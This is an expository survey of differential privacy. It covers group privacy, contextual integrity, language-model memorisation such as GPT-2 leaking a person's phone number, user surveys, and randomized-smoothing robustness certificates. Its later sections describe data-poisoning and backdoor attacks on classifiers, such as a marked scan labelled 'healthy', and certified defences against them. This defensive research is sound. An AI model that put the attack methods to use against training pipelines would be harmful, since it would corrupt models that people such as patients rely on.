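Suppose some outcome has a one-in-a-million chance without any of a person's records. With one record, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million. With ten, it can reach 2.2%. With 14 or more, the guarantee's upper limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the chance of this outcome.

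This worst case can occur in practice. If a messaging company counts the messages that mention a certain disease and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 before publishing the count, it gets ε = 1 for each message. One message changes the count by 1, which is less than the noise's standard deviation of 1.4. But a user who sent 50 such messages raises the count by 50, and anyone who knows roughly what the count would be without her will notice the difference.

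The company could instead set ε = 0.02 for each message, which gives ε = 1 for 50 messages but requires 50 times as much noise. In DP-SGD, developers can protect each user rather than each message by combining all of a user's gradients and clipping the result to length C. The noise stays the same, but the signal shrinks. If 1,000 users wrote 50 messages each, the clipped gradients add up to at most 1,000 × C, compared with 50,000 × C when each message's gradient is clipped separately.

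For language models, researchers have protected units ranging from a single word to all of a user's text. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, consider words and sentences too small to hide most secrets, except perhaps a password that falls within one record. VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a secret appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for the secret is only ε ≤ 20, which allows its presence to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about 485 million.

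### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy by whether information flows as the norms of its context allow. Brown and colleagues list five features of a flow:

- the person whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the recipient receives it

A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness expects him to discuss it with a specialist who is treating her, but not with her employer. The information is the same in both cases, and only the recipient and purpose differ.

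Differential privacy does not address whether data should be shared in the first place. Brown and colleagues mention the Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline that admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. If the company had trained its models with a very small ε, the models would have revealed almost nothing about any one conversation, but the company would still have received messages that people had sent to a counsellor.

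Dwork wrote that people usually associate a loss of privacy with a failure to control who has access to information, where it flows or how it is used. Differential privacy addresses what the results of a permitted analysis reveal, which remains a problem even when all these controls work.

The two ideas can therefore complement each other. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, propose using the norms of a context to choose ε. The mathematics leaves that choice open, and Dwork calls it "a social question". *PIMENTO* (2026) describes a text-querying system that translates norms written in ordinary language into database views, which determine what data a query may use. The system then applies differential privacy to the answers. The paper also raises the possibility that the norms could reduce the noise, since the noise does not need to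 hide facts that the norms already allow to be disclosed.

### Secrets in other people's messages

Brown and colleagues used contextual integrity to argue that differential privacy cannot guarantee what people expect of a "privacy-preserving" language model. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right contexts and to the right people.
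2. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, so its full guarantee applies to a secret only if the secret lies within one record.
3. People share secrets in conversation, so one secret may appear in text by many users, and nobody can say in advance how many.
4. The guarantee weakens to kε for a secret that k users mention, but a secret does not become less sensitive because more people know it.

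For example, suppose Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob replies by asking about custody of her children and later texts Charlie about the divorce. If the developers delete all of Alice's messages, both of Bob's remain. If they delete Alice and Bob's whole conversation, the message to Charlie remains. To protect the secret itself, they would have to compare training with and without all the messages that reveal it, including one that says only "she's getting a divorce". Finding them all requires understanding context, which differential privacy was meant to make unnecessary.

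The Panama Papers are an extreme case of the fourth premise. More than 300 journalists discussed these leaked financial documents for over a year and kept the subject confidential until they published their findings.

A secret may also belong to someone who contributed no data. Brown and colleagues found that an employee of the energy company Enron had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. If the number appears only in his emails, a guarantee for all of his data also protects the number, but his wife never had the choice of withholding it.

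The argument is convincing against any claim that differential privacy protects every secret, but how much protection is lost depends on ε and on how many users wrote about the secret. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie are the only users who wrote about the divorce, and the procedure guarantees ε = 0.1 for each user. The guarantee for the three together is then ε = 0.3. An attacker who starts with even odds and guesses whether their messages were in the training data is right at most 57.4% of the time. With ε = 1 for each user, the limit is 95.3%. For 300 journalists, even ε = 0.1 each adds up to 30, and the limit is almost 100%.

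Brown and colleagues concede that training with differential privacy is better than the same training without it, and that models often leak less than the proofs allow. They also consider the guarantee meaningful when each person contributes one record about herself, or when her secrets appear only in her own data, such as her search history.

Differential privacy treats Alice's case like that of Mary the smoker, and a defender of the definition might say it should, since both suffer from something that others could learn without their data. Contextual integrity distinguishes the cases because Mary's insurer applied a general finding about smokers, while the language model would repeat a particular fact that Alice had told a friend in confidence. This seems closer to how most people would judge them.

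Brown and colleagues recommend training language models only on text that its writers intended for the public, though they acknowledge that such text is difficult to identify. Developers could then adapt a model to a user's private text, if only that user can access the result. Asking for consent would not be enough, because one person cannot consent on another's behalf. They also note that people keep secrets by judging when to share them, not by forgetting them. In 2022 they thought language models lacked this judgement, and researchers have since tested newer models for it.

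### Are public data free of privacy claims?

Many developers treat everything on the public web as safe to use. They pretrain a model on web data without differential privacy, then adapt it to sensitive data with differential privacy. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses for several language models adapted this way. Pretraining also greatly helps image classifiers. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites an ImageNet accuracy of 86.8% at ε = 1 after pretraining on four billion web images.

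Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling such models private, because the guarantee covers only the data used for adaptation. They give the example of Peter W., a real person whose phone number, fax number and addresses GPT-2 memorised. He had included these details in a report to the government years earlier. Suppose a company adapts GPT-2 to its users' chat messages with ε = 0.1, and the resulting model gives out Peter's number. The company can truthfully say that its own training was differentially private, because GPT-2 had already memorised the number, but Peter would probably not be satisfied.

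Some text on the web was never meant to be published. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political and social topics, and the participants probably did not know that anyone had recorded them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue against blaming only whoever put the information online, since a model trained on it can spread it far beyond its original setting. They compare this to doxing, in which someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them where they are easy to find. Doxing is harmful even if every detail was already public. They present this as a moral argument and leave the law aside. Contextual integrity supports their argument, since Peter gave his number to people who might have questions about his report.

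Tramèr and colleagues argue that explaining the guarantee more clearly may not be enough, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand and dividing data into protected and unprotected kinds makes it harder. They fear that people who feel misled will also lose trust in uses of differential privacy such as the census, though this is a prediction, not a finding.

One proposal is to pretrain on carefully selected sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have consented. It is not known whether this would work as well. VaultGemma avoids the problem by applying differential privacy to all of its training text, but it performs considerably worse as a result.

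### Do benchmarks overstate the benefit?

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that common tests make public pretraining look more useful than it may be for sensitive data. All ten classes in CIFAR-10 also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes before the private training begins. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million web images, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any training on CIFAR-10, which gives the CIFAR-10 training data perfect privacy (ε = 0). The pretrained network that Bao and Bindschaedler adapted reached 97.83% at ε = 1. The two networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the private data may have added little.

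Some experiments treated ImageNet as the private dataset and took their "public" data from JFT, an image collection that Google has not released, even though ImageNet was easier to obtain.

Sensitive data may look different from web data. BASIC-L, another model trained on web data, classified 85.7% of ImageNet images correctly without further training, but only 59.6% of those in PCam, a medical dataset. Its developers described the second result as only slightly better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues cite a more encouraging later study, in which models pretrained on general images and adapted with differential privacy to medical datasets, including chest X-rays, came close to the best results without privacy. But the study did not include models trained privately from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the pretraining helped.

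The models that benefit most from pretraining may also be too large to run on a phone. Users must then send their private text to a company's server, and differential privacy for the training data does not protect that text. Since the paper first appeared, developers have put more effort into small models that avoid this problem.

### What people expect

People may assume that a "differentially private" system protects them from more than it does. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) surveyed 2,424 people in two studies. It distinguished the central model, in which an organisation collects the true data and adds noise to the results it releases, from the local model, in which each person's device adds noise to the data before sending it.

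In the first study, 1,216 people imagined being asked to share their salary with a transparency initiative or their medical records with a research charity. They chose which possible disclosures they would want to understand better before deciding whether to share. The table's last two columns show whether a typical system of each kind would prevent the disclosure.

| Who or what might reveal the data | Respondents who cared | Central model | Local model |
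|---|---|---|---|
| Other organisations that receive the data | 60.3% | No | Yes |
| The organisation collecting the data | 55.3% | No | Yes |
| Hackers | 52.1% | No | Yes |
| A data analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | No | Yes |
| Published graphs or charts | 40.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Law enforcement with a court order | 39.8% | No | Yes |

The central model prevents only disclosure through published results. Fewer people cared about this than about four of the other five kinds of disclosure. DP-SGD belongs to this model when developers hold the raw data. Some organisations use the central model differently. Uber, for example, used it to keep its own analysts from seeing exact data.

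Cummings and colleagues then told respondents how likely the disclosures they cared about were. Among people who cared about hackers, the odds of agreeing to share were about three times as high when told there was no risk as when told the risk was higher than that of a bank account breach. For published charts, the odds were 1.48 times as high, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Cummings and colleagues suggest, in line with contextual integrity, that people consider charts an appropriate use of data they give to research.

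For the second study, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, and wrote six typical ones. In one, differential privacy was "the gold standard in data privacy and protection"; in another, people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". The descriptions made people expect more protection against particular disclosures, but none made them more willing to share their data. The researchers think a description seldom addressed the disclosure that mattered to its reader.

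Xiong and colleagues had earlier found that promising differential privacy made people more willing to share information, especially sensitive information. However, they excluded participants who twice failed to show they understood the description. Their result may therefore apply to people who have learned what the guarantee means, while the later study by Cummings and colleagues better represents people who come across a description in ordinary life. Both studies measured what people said they would do. Cummings and colleagues also recruited through an online work platform that underrepresents older and less educated Americans.

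### Judging claims about differential privacy

Organisations that buy privacy software also have to interpret such claims. NIST, the US government's standards institute, gives the example of a vendor who promises that it will be impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. To help organisations judge such promises, it released *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

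The vendor's word "impossible" is doubtful, because even with ε = 1 an attacker could do much better than guessing about who is in the database. ε alone is also not enough to compare two products. One company might collect its users' raw messages and guarantee ε = 1 for each message, while another adds noise on each user's phone and guarantees ε = 1 for everything the user sends. Both could advertise "differential privacy with ε = 1", but the second offers far stronger protection.

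## Certifying predictions with the mathematics of privacy

The inequality that defines differential privacy can apply to any random procedure and any measure of distance between inputs, so the input need not be a dataset. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, applied it to a single image, treating its pixels as records. If a classifier adds enough noise to an image, a small change to the pixels can only slightly change the probabilities of its outputs. The researchers used this to prove that the classifier's final answer stays the same under such a change, and called the method PixelDP.

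| | Private training | PixelDP |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One training record | The pixels of one input |
| Distance | Number of records added or removed | L1 or L2 norm of the change |
| Random output | The trained model | The scores for that input |
| Guarantee | Any set of models is almost as likely with the record as without it | The label with the highest average score stays the same within a certified radius |

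PixelDP can guarantee a prediction only if the top label's score has a large enough lead. The privacy inequality shows just that the scores' distribution changes little, and a small change can still reverse the order of two labels with nearly equal scores.

### The PixelDP certificate

Let A_k(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that one noisy run of the classifier gives label k on image x, and let E[A_k(x)] be its average over the noise. The final classifier returns the label with the highest average. Suppose the scores satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for any two images x and x′ at most L apart. The proof has four steps:

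1. The average of a score between 0 and 1 is the area under the curve Pr[A_k(x) > t] from t = 0 to t = 1. The privacy inequality holds at every t, so it also holds for the areas: E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε E[A_k(x′)] + δ.
2. Let k be the top label on x. Rearranging step 1 gives a lower limit on its new average: E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε.
3. For any other label i, swapping x and x′ gives an upper limit: E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε E[A_i(x)] + δ.
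4. Label k stays on top if its lower limit exceeds the upper limit of every other label. Multiplying both sides by e^ε and collecting terms gives the condition E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Only the runner-up needs checking, since it has the highest upper limit. The factor e^ε appears twice because the attacker may lower the top label's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

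Suppose the averages are 0.8 and 0.1, and δ = 0.05. The two limits meet when e^ε = 2.5, since (0.8 − 0.05)/2.5 and 2.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 both equal 0.3. The certificate therefore holds for any ε below ln 2.5, or about 0.92. To turn this into a distance, Lecuyer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version of the rule for Gaussian noise that Abadi and colleagues cite. For noise added directly to the pixels, it requires a standard deviation of

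σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × L/ε

for ε up to 1. With σ = 0.5, the certified L2 radius is 0.5 × 0.92/2.54, or about 0.18. For L1 attacks the classifier can use Laplace noise, which has δ = 0. The top label then only has to score more than e^(2ε) times as much as the runner-up.

A δ of 0.05 would be far too large for protecting training records, but it is harmless here. No score exceeds 1, so the rare outcomes that δ allows can change an average score by at most δ. The certification condition already accounts for this change, so δ adds no chance of failure to the certificate.

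### PixelDP in practice

Developers can add the noise after an early layer instead of to the image, provided that the rest of the network uses only the noisy values. This works because no later computation can weaken a privacy guarantee. They have to scale the noise to that layer's sensitivity, which here means the most its output can change per unit of change in the image. They must also limit this sensitivity during training, or the network could learn weights in that layer so large that the noise hardly mattered.

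For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small network trained to reproduce its input, and placed that network in front of an existing classifier. With noise designed for L2 attacks of size 0.1, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. The model classified 59% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.09, a share called the certified accuracy at that radius. A distance of 0.09 corresponds to changing one colour value by 23 of its 255 brightness levels.

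Nobody can calculate the average scores of a large network exactly, so the classifier estimates them from repeated noisy runs. The certificate uses a cautious lower estimate for the top label and an upper one for the others. A certificate typically took 300 runs, which raised the time per image from 0.01 to 0.42 seconds. The estimates introduce a small chance of error, which more runs can reduce.

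### The exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the same Gaussian noise guarantees a much larger radius. Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Suppose f returns the top label with probability at least p_A and each other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within an L2 radius of

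R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.53, almost three times the PixelDP radius for the same noise and probabilities.

The formula comes from treating the noisy versions of an image as a cloud of points. Changing the image by a distance r moves the cloud by r. The base classifier gives the top label to a region that contains 80% of the original cloud, and the worst such region is the one that contains the least of the moved cloud. With Gaussian noise, the move changes a point's likelihood by a factor that depends only on the point's position along the direction of the move. The worst region therefore lies on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, as it would for a linear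 classifier.

For this region, the probability of the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, both probabilities reach about 41% at r = 0.53.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified without more information about the base classifier. For any perturbation longer than R, the smoothed answer changes for some base classifier with the same two probabilities.

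### Why the PixelDP radius is smaller

For an image 0.18 away from the original, the PixelDP calculation shows that the top label's average could fall from 80% to as low as 30% and the runner-up's could rise from 10% to as high as 30%. The exact limits are 68% and 18%.

Most of the gap comes from the rule that relates noise to ε and δ, which is convenient but looser than necessary. At this distance and ε = 0.92, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 satisfies the privacy inequality with a δ of about 0.001, but the rule sets δ at 0.05. Choosing a different δ in the rule does not help, because the largest radius it can certify is still about 0.18. Using the exact relation between ε and δ for Gaussian noise raises the certified radius to about 0.46.

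The rest of the gap comes from using the same ε and δ for both labels. Gaussian noise satisfies the inequality for a range of pairs, with δ shrinking as ε grows. Different pairs give the tightest limits on the top label's fall and the runner-up's rise. Choosing a separate pair for each label gives a radius of 0.53, the same as randomized smoothing.

The privacy inequality can give the exact radius if one uses the full privacy curve. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a general certificate of this kind for many types of noise. The same curve determines how well an attacker who sees one noisy image could guess which of two originals it came from.

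### The equivalence through Rényi divergence

Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, wrote both definitions in the same form. They compare two output distributions, with densities g₁ and g₂, by their Rényi divergence of order λ, where λ is greater than 1:

D_λ = (1/(λ − 1)) × ln ∫ g₂(y) × (g₁(y)/g₂(y))^λ dy

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. A larger λ gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely under g₁ than under g₂. As λ grows to infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the densities, which ε bounds in differential privacy with δ = 0. For two Gaussians whose centres are r apart, the divergence is λr²/(2σ²), so it equals 1 if r = σ and λ = 2. The moments accountant for DP-SGD adds up essentially the same quantity across training steps.

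The two definitions, with r for the distance, are:

- A random procedure M is Rényi differentially private if D_λ(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ ε for every x and x′ at most r apart.
- M is robust if, for a randomly drawn input x, the probability that some x′ within r of it has D_λ(M(x′), M(x)) > ε is at most γ.

If γ = 0, the definitions are equivalent, except that robustness ignores any set of inputs with probability zero. Pinot and colleagues note that the proof follows directly from the definitions. Researchers can therefore use theorems about noise from one field in the other. The noise need not be Gaussian, as *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also points out in its general account of smoothing.

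The equivalence has limits. With γ = 0.05, one input in twenty could have no protection, whereas differential privacy allows no exceptions, even for unusual datasets. This form of robustness also limits only how much the output distribution can change, so certifying a prediction still requires the top label to have a lead over the others.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

The differential privacy inequality limits only the effect of changes to the mechanism's input, which is the image in smoothing and the dataset in private training. Smoothing a classifier therefore gives its training records no privacy, and DP-SGD gives no certificate for test inputs. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure is not differentially private and that private training does not necessarily produce a model with PixelDP's guarantee. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness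 in Adversarial Learning* (2019) also notes that PixelDP does not protect the training data.

Neither robustness nor training-data privacy guarantees the other. A classifier that answers "healthy" to every image has an unlimited certified radius, but the fact that a training procedure produced it can still reveal that a patient's scan was in the data. A procedure that ignores its data and always produces the same fragile network is perfectly private (ε = 0), but an attacker can still fool the network with tiny changes to an image.

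Smoothing does not keep the test image private either. The final answer averages hundreds of noisy runs on the same image, which removes most of the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues do not intend this average to be differentially private, so they need not add up the privacy losses of the runs. Developers who want both guarantees need noise in training as well as at prediction.

### The cost of a certificate

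Certifying large radii takes many noisy runs. Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000 per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet and 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 runs. With that many runs, the classifier was right on 65% of ImageNet images and declined to answer on 12%.

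The number of runs also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 runs return the same label, they show only that its probability is at least about 99.993%, at the 99.9% confidence level used. The largest radius this can certify is about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to recognise, as the certified accuracies on ImageNet show:

| σ | Accuracy without attack | L2 radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
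|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros do not mean that attacks succeeded. At σ = 0.25, for example, 100,000 runs cannot certify any radius above about 0.95.

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 43%, far below the 80.53% that RobustBench listed for its best network at the same radius in late 2020. Part of the gap is due to differences between the networks. But a certificate also has to hold for the worst base classifier with the observed probabilities, while AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses to measure accuracy, may miss adversarial examples.

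### Better base classifiers

Since 2019, researchers have raised certified accuracy mainly by improving the base classifier. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. Carlini and colleagues instead removed the noise with an existing diffusion model, then labeled the image with an existing classifier (described in Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*). A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to predict the noise in an image. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it still applies when the base classifier includes a diffusion model.

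The diffusion model never predicts the noise perfectly. The cleaned image equals the original plus σ times the error in the predicted noise, so heavier noise tends to leave the image further from those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues confirmed this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, using L2 distance and LPIPS.

Their remedy resembles adversarial training. For each training image, they search for noise that makes the cleaned version as hard as possible to classify, then train the classifier on that version. They claim the best certified accuracies so far for L2 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the 2019 figures above no longer show what smoothing can achieve.

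*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) again uses differential privacy. Its denoising process accesses the image repeatedly, adding noise each time, and keeps the total privacy loss within a fixed budget. The certificate follows from this total. Taking a vote over five denoised versions of an image instead of using one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

### Weakness against L-infinity attacks

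Gaussian smoothing gives poor certificates for L-infinity attacks on images with many pixels. An attacker who changes all d values of an image by r moves it an L2 distance of r√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Certifying an L-infinity radius of 4/255, which RobustBench uses for ImageNet, therefore requires an L2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table above. An L2 certificate of 0.5 covers L-infinity changes of only about a third of one brightness level.

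A better conversion between the norms would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues proved that the two probabilities alone cannot certify any perturbation longer than R, and the largest L-infinity changes reach that length. A stronger certificate would need more information about the base classifier or a different kind of noise. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms.

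PixelDP has the same weakness. Earlier methods, which worked only on small networks, had certified MNIST classifiers against L-infinity changes of 0.1. Lecuyer and colleagues calculated that PixelDP would need an L2 radius of 2.8 to match this, about ten times what it could achieve. Their CIFAR-10 network was also less accurate than that of Mądry and colleagues under actual L-infinity attacks, with 69% against 77% at a radius of 0.01 and 0% against 22% at 0.06.

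Higher resolution does not remove the problem. If an image has twice the width and height, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. Developers can therefore double σ without losing accuracy, which doubles the certified L2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the L-infinity radius stays the same.

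## Privacy as robustness to changed training data

Differential privacy is a form of robustness to changes in the training data rather than in the test input. It limits how much one record can change the distribution of trained models, whether the record is genuine or planted by an attacker. Private training therefore gives some protection against poisoning, but it does not guarantee that the resulting models resist altered test inputs.

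### Several changed records

Group privacy, the weaker guarantee for several records, applies to an attacker's changes just as it does to a user with 50 records. If δ = 0, an attacker who changes k records can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(kε). This factor is about 2.7 when ε = 0.1 and k = 10, and about 148 when ε = 1 and k = 5. If δ is positive, the attacker can also add up to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the probability, which is about 16δ in the first case and 86δ in the second.

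Replacing a record counts as two changes under the definition used so far, because it removes one record and adds another. Research on poisoning and robust estimation often counts a replacement as one change. The values of ε in this section follow that convention unless they concern added or removed records.

Suppose that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a bad model, for example one that misses the disease in a particular patient's scan. The table shows how high this chance can rise when an attacker changes some of the records (δ = 0):

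| ε | 1 record | 5 records | 10 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The limit never quite reaches 100%, because the chance of a good model cannot shrink by more than the same factor. But once kε exceeds about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, the guarantee gives almost no protection against this outcome. At ε = 8, which is common in private image classification, a single poisoned record is enough to exceed that threshold.

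### A defence against poisoning

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to derive a general limit on poisoning attacks. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the random numbers the algorithm will draw. She may change, add or delete up to k records. She tries to minimize J, the average of a nonnegative cost function that measures how far the trained model is from what she wants.

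If the procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, an attacker who changes k records cannot reduce this average below e^(−kε) × J, where J is its value on clean data. To reduce the average to a tenth of J, she must therefore change at least ln(10)/ε records, or at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = 1. The proof uses the first step of the PixelDP certificate, with the cost in place of a label's score.

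With a positive δ, the lower bound on the cost reaches zero after a finite number of changes. For example, consider a cost that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 on clean data. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker can change 86 records. This makes little practical difference, because even with δ = 0 the bound would be only about 0.0001 at that point.

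Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner. One adds a random term to the loss before minimising it, and the other adds noise to the trained parameters. The attack selects k records and adjusts them by gradient descent. In one experiment, a classifier with ε = 0.1 learned from the records of 310 orthopaedic patients to predict whether a patient's spine was abnormal. The attack's objective had to fall below 0.69 for the classifier to call ten similar abnormal patients normal, and changing at most 100 records achieved this. In another experiment, changing 100 of 1,598 records made a model with ε = 1 rate a poor wine highly.

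Changing only 10 of 317 records in an artificial dataset had little effect. In every experiment, the attacks did less damage than the theory allows. At ε = 1 with 100 changed records, the theory allows almost any amount of damage, so any resistance the wine model showed did not come from its privacy guarantee. The gap may exist because the guarantee does not account for how a particular learner works, or because stronger attacks have not yet been found.

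### Certifying predictions against backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. She might add scans with a small mark in the corner to the training data, all labelled "healthy", and later put the same mark on a diseased patient's scan. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies that a prediction stays the same even if she changes up to R training records and moves the test input by up to a given distance.

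The method treats training and prediction as one random procedure whose input is the dataset together with the test image. Its answer is the label that this procedure returns most often. The certificate takes four steps:

1. Divide the procedure into random steps, such as the updates of DP-SGD and the noise added to the test image.
2. For each step, find two distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the step's outputs before and after any permitted attack.
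3. Combine these pairs numerically to obtain the privacy profile of the whole procedure, δ(ε), which gives the smallest valid δ for each ε.
4. Estimate from repeated runs how often the procedure returns each label, and check whether the top label must stay ahead.

If p₁ is a lower estimate of the top label's probability and p₂ an upper estimate of the runner-up's, the prediction is certified when

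max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is the lowest probability the attack could give the top label. The second is 1 minus the highest probability it could give the runner-up. Here ε can also be negative.

The "primal" description of privacy in the title gives the lowest false negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false positive rate. It leads directly to a robustness certificate but is hard to calculate for a procedure that combines different kinds of randomness. The privacy profile is the equivalent "dual" description, and existing privacy software can combine profiles from different steps.

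One training method the paper covers is Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the data into N parts by a fixed rule and trains a model on each, much as PATE trains its teachers. Adding or removing R records affects at most R models. If the procedure picks one model at random and adds noise to the test image, the procedure's profile is R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_b(ε), where δ_b is the profile of the noise alone.

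Suppose there are 100 parts, the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5, and the top two labels have probabilities of 80% and 10%, as in the smoothing example above. The formula then gives these certified L2 radii for the test image:

| Training records added or removed | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.12 |
| 35 or more | none |

With 35 changed records, the attacker might be able to reverse the prediction without altering the test image at all.

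DP-SGD's privacy guarantee needs a numerical calculation, but the paper gives an approximation. With enough noise and small batches, an update protects the data about as well as adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/q, where σ is the noise multiplier and q is the probability that a record enters the batch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, σ was 3 and q was 128/50,000, so σ/q is about 1,170. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 updates, which reduces the effective noise by a factor of √3,125 to about 21. With the same label probabilities of 80% and 10%, a prediction would be certified against about 22 added or removed images out of 50,000, if the test image stays the same.

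The paper reports higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than an earlier analysis based on Rényi divergence. It also corrects a mistake in that analysis, which assumed that several added records could change the sum of the gradients no more than one record could. All the experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

These certificates require a lot of computation. With DP-SGD, developers have to train many models to estimate the label probabilities, and they need a separate calculation for each of the R + 1 ways to divide R changes between additions and removals. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote of these models, so a hospital that trains and uses a single private model does not get it.

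### Private and robust estimators

In the 1960s, Tukey and Huber began the systematic study of robust statistics, which deals with corrupted data. An estimator calculates a property of a population, such as its average age, from a sample. It is robust if, for most samples, its error stays below some limit α even after an attacker replaces a fraction τ of the records.

Differential privacy is stricter than robust estimation in two ways. It must hold for every possible dataset, not only for typical samples, and it requires the whole distribution of outputs to stay nearly the same, while a robust estimator's output only has to stay close to the truth. But robust estimators can often tolerate corruption of a constant fraction of the data, such as 5%, while a privacy guarantee usually covers changes to only about 1/ε records.

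A differentially private estimator is automatically robust to some extent. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) give a short proof of this well-known fact in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. If the estimator's error exceeds α with probability β on clean data, it does so with probability at most e^(kε) × β after an adversary replaces k records. For example, if an estimator with ε = 0.1 has a 0.01% chance of exceeding α on clean data, that chance is at most 1% after 46 records are replaced.

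To tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted records, the estimator needs a much smaller failure probability. If an attacker corrupts 1% of 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, the failure probability can grow by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. At ε = 1, the factor is e^100. Asi and colleagues credit Georgiev and Hopkins with observing in 2022 that private algorithms are this robust if ε and the failure probability are small enough. Georgiev and Hopkins used this as evidence that some private estimation problems are computationally hard, since a fast private algorithm would also solve a robust estimation problem quickly.

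Converting a robust estimator into a private one requires an additional mechanism because a robust estimator may be deterministic. In 2009, Dwork and Lei introduced a general method called propose-test-release. It proposes a limit on how much the estimate can change, tests privately whether the dataset is safely within the range where that limit holds, and, if so, releases the estimate with noise. Its error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε.

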